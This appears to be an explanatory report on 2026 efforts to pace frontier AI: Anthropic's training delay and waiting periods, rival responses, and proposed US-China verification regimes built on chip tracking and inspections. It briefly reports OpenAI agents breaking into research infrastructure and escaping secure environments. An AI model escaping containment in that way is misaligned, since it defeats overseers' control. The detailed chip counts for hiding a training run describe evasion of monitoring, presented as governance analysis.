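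Anthropic also announced that it had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports that the delay was mainly meant to protect the model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy it) and to improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision and that he would extend the delay if necessary.

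As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve the capabilities of later models. This gives researchers time to study the new model before it influences its successor. Anthropic can still use the model for safety and security work during the wait.

Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff from teams that improve its models to teams that work on alignment, security and monitoring, and plans to move more than a hundred others. It withheld some new models from the public because its misuse filters were not yet good enough for them, and restricted another within the company while it ran further tests. It has begun giving outside evaluators the access Amodei promised in September.

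These steps put Anthropic's competitive position at risk. Amodei pointed out that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a rival could use a six-week delay to catch up or pull ahead. The delay also seems to have gone beyond Anthropic's policy from earlier in 2026, which required one only if the company had a clear lead or if every rival with highly capable AI was careful. Amodei's description of the race suggests that Anthropic had no clear lead, and nobody had shown that all of those rivals were careful.

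### How much time the steps gain

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland (2026) explains in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the estimate comes from the group's model of how AI speeds up research on its successors, which the group uses to project how long a restriction would delay AI from reaching a given level. The results vary widely, so the group reports the median. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

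The effect is so small because Anthropic delayed one training run but its staff can keep testing ideas and writing better algorithms, with help from the models they already have. To illustrate with invented numbers, if the next model would make research 6 percent faster, going without it for 42 days would set research back by about two and a half days.

A waiting period has more effect because it applies again after every new model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same forecasting model to estimate how much this would delay superintelligence.

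| Wait after each new model | Delay until AI research is fully automated | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | | | 126 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | |

Lifland estimated the figures for automated research and white-collar work, assuming that companies keep to the wait throughout the period of rapid progress. For the longer wait, he also assumed a start in January 2027 and coverage of every small improvement to a model, which he called generous. Gould and Bostock explain that even a 60-day wait gains only about four months because researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Both estimates rely on the same forecasting model, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

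If these estimates are roughly right, none of the waits comes close to the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. But the length of the training delay doesn't fully measure its value. If Anthropic spends the six weeks making its weights much harder to steal, the benefit will last beyond January, even though dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have without the delay. The embedded evaluators will have to judge whether it has done so, because outsiders can see the delay but not how the company uses it.

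### Whether any rival reciprocated

OpenAI had already slowed down once before Amodei's first essay. After discovering on 20 July that agents had broken into its research infrastructure, it paused one kind of training on its newest model, Astra, for about two weeks, according to the Chinese news report *AI越强，OpenAI和Anthropic为什么反而想踩刹车？* (凤凰网, 2026). In August it confined Astra to a more secure environment because early evidence suggested that the model's hacking abilities might have reached a critical level.

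Over the next week, the computing power that OpenAI gave to models of Astra's class fell by a further 59.2 percent, but increases for other models offset about 85 percent of the reduction. OpenAI had therefore slowed work on the model it considered dangerous without slowing its overall research much. Fortune reported that OpenAI paused training for a second time in late September, after its agents again escaped from a secure environment.

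Both pauses were responses to OpenAI's own accidents, so they are weak evidence of what agreement between rivals can achieve. The promise of embedded evaluators is better evidence. Anthropic made the commitment publicly, and Altman said within days that OpenAI would do the same. Four other companies then made a related commitment to auditors through the accord, although pressure from the White House may explain that better than Anthropic's example does.

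The response on slowing down itself was weaker. A few hours after Amodei's second essay, OpenAI published its own proposal for industry limits, but it did not match the 14-day wait or the training delay. By early December, Google, SpaceXAI and Meta had not publicly announced matching steps either. A few days is a short time for a large company to change its plans, and some may have slowed down without saying so. Still, Anthropic's steps have so far been unilateral, and there is no sign that it took them in exchange for anything from a rival.

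Besides direct exchange, Amodei relies on a "race to the top", in which companies copy each other's safety practices to attract staff and customers. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This could spread practices that burden a company less than losing a good researcher would, but it is less likely to persuade a rival to give up six weeks of a race.

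### Whose interests a slowdown serves

David Sacks, the former White House AI official, thinks the call for a slower pace is an attempt at regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to protect themselves from competition. In September he challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. In November he discussed the details of a draft law that he said Anthropic's lobbyists were circulating in Congress.

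According to Sacks, the draft defines a frontier model as one trained with at least 10^25 computing operations, while the largest models now use about 10^27, a hundred times as many. California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26. He also objects that the draft counts computing power from all stages of training. A start-up that made small changes to a freely available model above the threshold might then need audits, embedded evaluators and risk assessments. OpenAI and Anthropic could afford these more easily than a small company.

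Amodei says that Anthropic wants rules that apply entirely or mainly to frontier companies. If Sacks describes the draft correctly, its threshold is too low for that aim, but Congress could raise it. The broader suspicion is harder to answer, because if every company slows down equally, those behind lose a chance to overtake the leaders.

A waiting period, however, does not obviously favour the leader. It restricts the company with the best new model most, because that company has the most to gain from using the model in research, and a rival two months behind can use the time to catch up. Anthropic has also begun to bear some of the burden before any law requires it, as Sacks demanded in September. Its steps are small and only partly meet his demand, but a company that only wanted to burden its competitors would not have needed to take them.

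Some readers whose comments InfoQ collected objected that companies would withhold their strongest models from the public while continuing to develop and use them internally. Ordinary people would then have weaker AI than governments and large companies, and the race would continue out of public view. Anthropic's paused releases are open to this objection, but its waiting period is less so because it limits what the company itself may do with a new model.

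Other critics think the companies should not decide how much caution is enough. Anthropic chose the length of its wait, will judge which models advance the frontier and can end the experiment when it likes. OpenAI's proposal gives the industry more to agree on, but in *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) described the proposal's evolving limits as "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". Amodei would reply that this is why he wants a law. Lifland expects the government's decisions to be disputed, but he supports giving it power to block dangerous models because he trusts the companies even less to weigh the risks of their own work.

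The critics most worried about superintelligence say the plan does far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when he needs to stop. He assumes for the sake of argument that recursive self-improvement would become extremely dangerous after six more generations of Claude, in which case a 14-day wait for each generation would add only 84 days.

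Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with much of the proposed law but doubts the strategy behind it. The strategy requires Anthropic to stay near the front to encourage other companies to adopt better practices, but this also encourages them to race to superintelligence. Mowshowitz argues that this is a bad trade-off if even the best practices in the industry are still inadequate.

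Lifland wants American companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have the companies resume as slowly as they could without losing. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead will last. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. They disagree partly about how hard alignment is. If it needs only another year or two of work, American companies might do most of it before China catches up, but if it needs ten years, no plan that leaves out China can succeed.

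### What OpenAI and Anthropic still dispute

By the end of November, both companies had rejected a complete halt, supported outside evaluators and accepted that a developer should not pass certain levels of capability without adequate safeguards. They differed on what to measure, when to slow down and who should decide.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, uses "superintelligence" in its usual sense and proposes limits on how capable it becomes compared with people. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improved. In *Today's AI safety posts*, Reece (2026) says that Amodei is more concerned with how fast AI advances, and OpenAI with how much smarter than people it should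 become.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Main thing to limit | The speed at which new models help build better ones | How far AI's capabilities exceed people's |
| When to slow down | After every frontier model, and at capability levels that safeguards have not caught up with | At agreed capability levels, until developers show that their safeguards are sufficient |
| Shared measure | No single measure | Perplexity |
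| Who should set the limits | The government, by law | The industry, starting with shared standards |

The waiting period slows every new model, whether or not anyone has found a danger. It is simple to apply because nobody has to measure a model's capabilities beyond deciding that it advances the frontier. OpenAI's limits would not delay a model until it reached one of them. The delay could then last much longer than 14 days, but only if the companies had agreed in advance on how to tell that the model had reached the limit.

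OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A lower figure means the model gave a higher probability to the words that actually came next. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that Pachocki proposed perplexity as a common standard on 22 November. According to InfoQ, companies would promise not to pass a chosen value until they had reached certain safety milestones, such as a better way to monitor a model than reading its written reasoning.

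OpenAI published figures to show how this might work. On a logarithmic scale, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and later models below 0.8. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) calculates from OpenAI's data that the underlying measure has improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. This finding, which outsiders could not have made without the disclosure, supports Amodei's claim that progress has sped up.

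Turning perplexity into a limit is harder. Pachocki says that with a model at about 0.76, OpenAI began to solve one open mathematical problem after another. A fairly small change in the score therefore came with a large change in ability, and nobody can be sure beforehand at what score the next such change will happen. Developers also improve models after pretraining, for example by training them to reason for longer, and this can add dangerous abilities that the score does not reflect. OpenAI calculated its figures on its own code, so rivals would need a common set of text that none of them had used in training.

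According to Euronews' *Who decides when AI should slow down?* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic were sharing data on the pace of their progress by 8 December but still disagreed about how to measure it and when to slow down. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowing that a rival is close behind can make a company less careful. Sharing data is more likely to help if the companies agree on a limit before the data show that one of them is about to reach it, because that company would then have the most to lose by agreeing.

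## Proposals for verified limits on AI development

Three recent proposals describe how the United States and China could limit AI development together and check that each complied. They range from a halt that could last decades to a pause of one month.

The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose leaders expect superintelligence to kill everyone if developers build it with anything like current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty that would stop AI from advancing towards superintelligence until researchers knew how to align it.

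The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, also called Plan A, is a detailed scenario of what the group thinks governments should do. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group thinks people can delay superintelligence until the world is ready, but not prevent it. The group would slow AI as much as alignment research needs, and it expects the agreement to break down eventually.

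The philosopher William MacAskill suggests a much shorter pause in *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion* (2026), which the research organisation Forethought published as a work in progress. The United States would promise in advance to stop frontier development for a month once an intelligence explosion was about to begin. During that month, countries would draft treaties on AI and on the problems it would soon cause, such as new weapons and competition for resources in space.

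| | MIRI draft | Plan A | MacAskill's convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Large training runs, and research that makes AI more capable | The pace of frontier research and the use of AI chips | All frontier development, for one month |
| Threshold | No training above 10^24 operations, and none above 10^22 without approval | AI research must not outrun alignment research | Experts decide, guided by technical and economic measures |
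| Who joins | The United States and China, then as many countries as possible | The United States and China | The United States, and any country that verifiably pauses too |
| Response to a breach | Sanctions, then sabotage or force | Either country can halt the chips | Exclusion from the convention |
| What members gain | Safety from superintelligence, and supervised use of AI chips | Safety, and for China access to algorithms and time to catch up | A voice in the new rules, and for the United States less risk of theft or attack |

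The MIRI limit of 10^24 operations is low enough that between 50 and 100 models had already passed it by mid-2025, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 to train. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using these models but would ban training them further with more than 10^23 operations. They would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so they limit computing power and leave a margin for better algorithms. The treaty's technical staff could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

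### Following the chips

The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives two reasons for concentrating on computing power. Developers can't train frontier models without huge amounts of it, and the machines that supply it are easier to find than data or algorithms.

Inspectors would start at the chip factories. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a small number of factories could therefore record most new chips and follow them to their buyers. China is building its own supply chain, so inspectors would need access there too. Plan A would similarly require chip factories, buyers and data centres to register and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI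 Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

Chips that companies have already sold are harder to trace. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought 100,000 to 1 million H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, into China. Investigators could compare manufacturers' sales records with what owners declare and look into the differences. In Plan A, governments trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). If the world had the equivalent of 20 million H100s, the untraced 1.5 percent would still be equivalent to 300,000 H100s.

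As the next step, the MIRI draft gives governments 120 days to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register would list each cluster's location and its chips' serial numbers. Governments would update it every 90 days and announce any transfer of chips two weeks in advance. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors confirmed their destruction, so that nobody could report working chips as scrap. Companies could keep ownership of their chips, but owners of small clusters might have to move theirs to a monitored data centre and use them remotely.

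Each government would also look for sites the other had not declared. An H100 uses 700 watts, so 10,000 of them use 7 megawatts, not counting the cooling. Satellites can detect the power lines, substations and waste heat of a data centre that large. Inspectors could visit any building that used an unusual amount of electricity, including aluminium smelters, which need similar power lines. Scher and colleagues think that sites with 10,000 chips would be fairly easy to find and sites with fewer than 100 quite difficult. They aren't sure about sites with 1,000.

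A determined government could try to hide a large AI project. Plan A's designers considered a secret Chinese project under a hydroelectric dam, where power lines would not reveal it, and concluded that it would probably fail. But *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges substantial uncertainty about covert projects and says that team members had different intuitions about them.

### Checking what the chips do

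Under the MIRI draft, a data centre could run existing models but could not train a large new one, so inspectors would have to tell the two apart. With 2025 methods, chips have to exchange far more data to train a model than to run one. Inspectors could connect the chips with slower cables, which would be fast enough for answering users' questions but not for training. They could also install cameras and measure power use, heat and network traffic from outside the machines. A training method that needed less communication would work even over the slow cables, which is one reason the draft bans research on such methods.

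Training records allow a more direct check. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, while the developer kept a record of the whole run. An inspector could later repeat part of the calculation and check whether the result matched the snapshot. If a developer had falsified 1 percent of its record, an inspector who repeated 300 randomly chosen pieces would have about a 95 percent chance of finding a false one. But this method can't detect training on chips the inspector doesn't know about.

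The MIRI draft adds inspection before training starts. A developer planning a training run of 10^22 to 10^24 operations would have to show its code and data to the treaty's staff, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The run could use only techniques on an approved list, and the staff could stop it if the model showed worrying abilities.

If one government suspected a secret site, it could ask for a challenge inspection, and the other would have to open the site within 24 hours. The draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. However, a council initially made up of the United States and China would have to approve each inspection unanimously, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. A refusal would look suspicious, but it might only mean that the site held other military secrets.

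People who work on a secret project may also report it. The draft forbids retaliation against whistleblowers, voids any confidentiality agreement that would silence them, and offers them and their families asylum abroad. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, so intelligence agencies might notice if many of them changed jobs or disappeared from public view. Still, the Soviet biological weapons programme was much larger and stayed mostly hidden until a defector exposed it.

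Governments could begin some of these checks now, while others depend on technology that doesn't exist yet.

| Method | State of the technology |
|---|---|
| Sales records, registers and visits | Available |
| Satellite images and electricity data | Available, but useful mainly for large sites |
| Cameras and tamper-evident seals | Routine at nuclear sites |
| Slower cables between chips | Available, but new training methods could defeat them |
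| Chips that report their location or can be shut off remotely | In development |
| Repeating parts of a training run without exposing the developer's secrets | Needs research |
| Telling whether someone is using an existing model for banned research | Nobody knows how reliable it would be |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly distinguishes visits, which could begin immediately, from chips that prove their own location. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that chips able to withstand tampering by a capable government would take two to five years to develop. They had seen little progress by late 2025, but thought engineers could modify existing chips in one or two years if governments already knew where the chips were. Astral Codex Ten also estimates that the technology for Plan A is one to two years away.

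### How many chips a secret training run needs

Suppose a developer wants to secretly train a model in 90 days using 10^24 operations, the limit in the MIRI draft. An H100 chip can perform at most 990 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, and about twice as many with less precise 8-bit numbers. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so Scher and colleagues assume they reach half the 8-bit maximum, or about 990 trillion operations per second.

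There are 7.776 million seconds in 90 days, so one chip completes about 7.7 × 10^21 operations. The developer would need about 130 chips to perform 10^24 operations, or about 260 with 16-bit numbers.

At 2025 prices, 130 chips would cost about $4 million, and they would use 91 kilowatts, far too little for a satellite to detect. The developer could also divide them among nine sites, each below the 16-chip limit. Under the draft, chips that work together count as one cluster wherever they are, but inspectors would first have to discover that they were connected.

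However, a model of that size would not be at the frontier. The largest models now take about 10^27 operations to train, so training one in 90 days would require about 130,000 chips and 91 megawatts of power. Inspectors would probably find a site that large.

Better algorithms make AI development easier to hide by reducing the computing power it needs. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. The table shows how many H100 chips a developer would need to run for 90 days if that trend continued.

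| Years from now | To match a model that takes 10^24 operations today | To match a model that takes 10^27 operations today |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 130,000 |
| 1 | 43 | 43,000 |
| 2 | 14 | 14,000 |
| 3 | 5 | 4,800 |
| 5 | 1 | 530 |

A secret project to match today's best models would therefore be easy to find now, but finding one would be uncertain in three years and difficult in five. Progress could also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computing power by a factor of 7.2 on its own. Another advance of that size would reduce the number of chips needed from 130 to 18.

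The draft has a more immediate gap. It bans further training of existing models that uses more than 10^23 operations, a tenth of the main limit, but 16 chips, which nobody would have to register, could reach that in 73 days. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might have to lower the cluster limit to 8 chips, but 8 chips could still reach the training limit in 146 days. This gap could matter because anyone can download many existing models, and improving one takes much less computing power than building one.

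### Whether to restrict research

The table shows why Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, although they call such restrictions "normally a bad idea". If algorithms kept improving, governments would eventually have to monitor home computers. The draft would ban work on more efficient training methods and more powerful AI chips but allow AI research for particular uses, such as finding new drugs.

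To enforce the ban, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in organisations doing similar work. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few people with ordinary computers could escape notice. They hope that most researchers would obey the law and that most dangerous work would stop without funding or publication.

Plan A would make frontier research public instead. Companies could then no longer hide dangerous discoveries, and outsiders could check that nobody had trained a model to be secretly loyal to its owner. But a secret project could also use the published methods, and would then need fewer chips. Critics also object that the plan does little to stop someone from finding a completely new way to build AI with far less computing power. Supporters can reply that most algorithmic progress has depended on large experiments,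 which the plan would make visible.

The MIRI draft controls the training of new models much more strictly than the use of old ones, which creates a further problem when AI systems can do research themselves. Scher and colleagues could defend that choice in 2025 because models then did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. AI is now helping to build its successors, so data centres that the draft allows to keep running could be doing the research it bans.

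Scher and colleagues anticipated this, warning that if governments waited until AI could automate research, they would have to monitor how people used existing models, which is more intrusive than monitoring training. Forbidden research would be much harder to recognise than a request for help with a biological weapon, because improving an AI system looks like ordinary programming.

### Secrets and military data centres

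Under the MIRI draft, Chinese inspectors would enter American data centres and see the code and data for some training runs. As Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts, each government would worry about what else the inspectors might learn. The draft forbids inspectors to take away storage devices or data, and it lets sensitive sites rely more on automatic measurements and less on foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues admit that such exceptions could make the agreement look unfair, and an exempt military data centre would be an obvious place to cheat.

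None of these methods would check the AI inside a drone or another weapon. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects severe political resistance to detailed rules for such devices. Harack also thinks research now could make future inspections cheaper and less threatening to the countries that accept them.

### Enforcement against a nuclear power

If sanctions failed, the MIRI draft would allow countries to sabotage, seize or bomb the equipment of anyone trying to build superintelligence. Members would promise not to treat such an attack as aggression, but a government under attack might break that promise. Scher and colleagues want the threat in writing so that nobody misunderstands it. They cite the cyberattack and air strikes on Iran's nuclear programme as precedents. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, so these cases are weak evidence of what would happen if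 the United States bombed a data centre in China. Sanctions also failed to stop North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb.

A country might also break the agreement openly. If it expelled the inspectors from a data centre with 100,000 H100s, it could complete a training run of 10^24 operations in less than three hours. A run of 10^27 would take about 117 days, which would give other countries some time to respond, but with a million chips the same run would take only 12 days. Scher and colleagues considered destroying all AI chips to make this kind of breakout much slower, but decided the chips were too useful. Keeping them also means that a secret project with 100,000 chips would matter less if monitored data centres had millions.

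Plan A tries to ensure, without a war, that neither country would gain by breaking the agreement. Software on the chips would eventually let either country stop them at any time, and each country would keep its newest computers in places the other could reach. If the agreement collapsed, a cheater would lose the machines it needed to get ahead. But each government would depend on its rival's permission to run much of its economy. The rival could threaten to stop the chips during a dispute over Taiwan or trade, and hackers might learn to stop them too.

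MacAskill's convention has no comparable means of enforcement. He acknowledges that the United States might soon become powerful enough to ignore the convention's decisions, but replies that it might keep its word anyway or agree to develop AI jointly with other countries. His month-long pause would also be difficult to verify in time, since the MIRI draft allows 120 days just to register chips. Satellites and inspectors could confirm that the largest data centres were not training new models, but only if governments had arranged access beforehand.

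The convention also depends on experts declaring at the right time that the threshold has been reached. MacAskill expects an intelligence explosion to take months or a few years, and thinks the leading country will be more than a month ahead. If the explosion happened within days, the convention would meet too late. A reader of the proposal warned that the experts might declare an explosion when none was happening, or that everyone might wait for one while the dangers of gradual progress built up.

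### Who would hold power

An agency that tracks chips, approves training and questions researchers could be used for repression. Scher and colleagues accept this risk but consider an uncontrolled race worse, because between one and ten people might control the first aligned superintelligence. They suggest limiting the agency's powers and having several countries control it. At first, though, only two countries would hold a veto, and one of them is a dictatorship.

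Astral Codex Ten defends Plan A's chip rules by comparing them to long-accepted regulations on ordinary products such as food. The comparison works well for registering factories and inspecting data centres, but less well for a foreign government's power to shut those data centres down.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, thinks better inspections would not settle the main disagreement. Plan A makes an agreement attractive to China by giving it access to American algorithms and time to catch up, but Washington is likely to refuse those concessions. If the United States kept a decisive lead instead, China would see the agreement as a way to hold it back. The MIRI draft also has this serious problem, because it would end the American lead in AI and freeze China's chip industry. Scher and colleagues answer that a government that believed in a 10 percent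 risk of extinction would accept those losses. In November 2025 they saw no political will for their treaty, and Trump's opposition to global AI rules a year later suggests little has changed.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes the related objection that Plan A explains in detail how the two governments would see each other's computing power, but not how they would then make decisions. For example, they might agree that a new model had reached a certain score and still disagree about whether it was too dangerous to use.

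### What anyone has tested

The best evidence that inspectors could monitor data centres comes from other industries. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear sites around the world with more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals. Two government inspectors work at every commercial nuclear power plant in the United States. So governments can accept outsiders at sensitive sites for decades. But illegal calculations would be harder to detect than uranium, which a radiation sensor can identify, because a chip looks the same whether its calculations are legal or illegal.

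The methods designed for AI have much less evidence behind them. No rival governments have publicly tested them in each other's data centres. *If you can't trust then verify* describes a 2026 draft design by Cankaya that would let adversaries check what is happening inside a data centre, but many parts of it still need extensive work. The evaluators Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could provide useful experience, although a company that invites its own inspectors has less reason to deceive them than a state hiding a military project.

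Scher and colleagues propose building up to their treaty in stages. In the first, the United States and China would declare some of their chips and start research on verification. In the second, they would open secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential reports on their most important AI systems, and announce large training runs in advance. The incident channel that the two governments agreed to establish in September 2026 would fit the second stage, but neither government has agreed to report training runs.

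In a 2026 report on automated AI research, the American think tank IFP recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. The two governments could begin by letting each other's inspectors count the chips in one commercial data centre and compare the total with the manufacturers' sales records. This would require no new technology, and any mismatch would expose a fault in the method before either country had given anything up.
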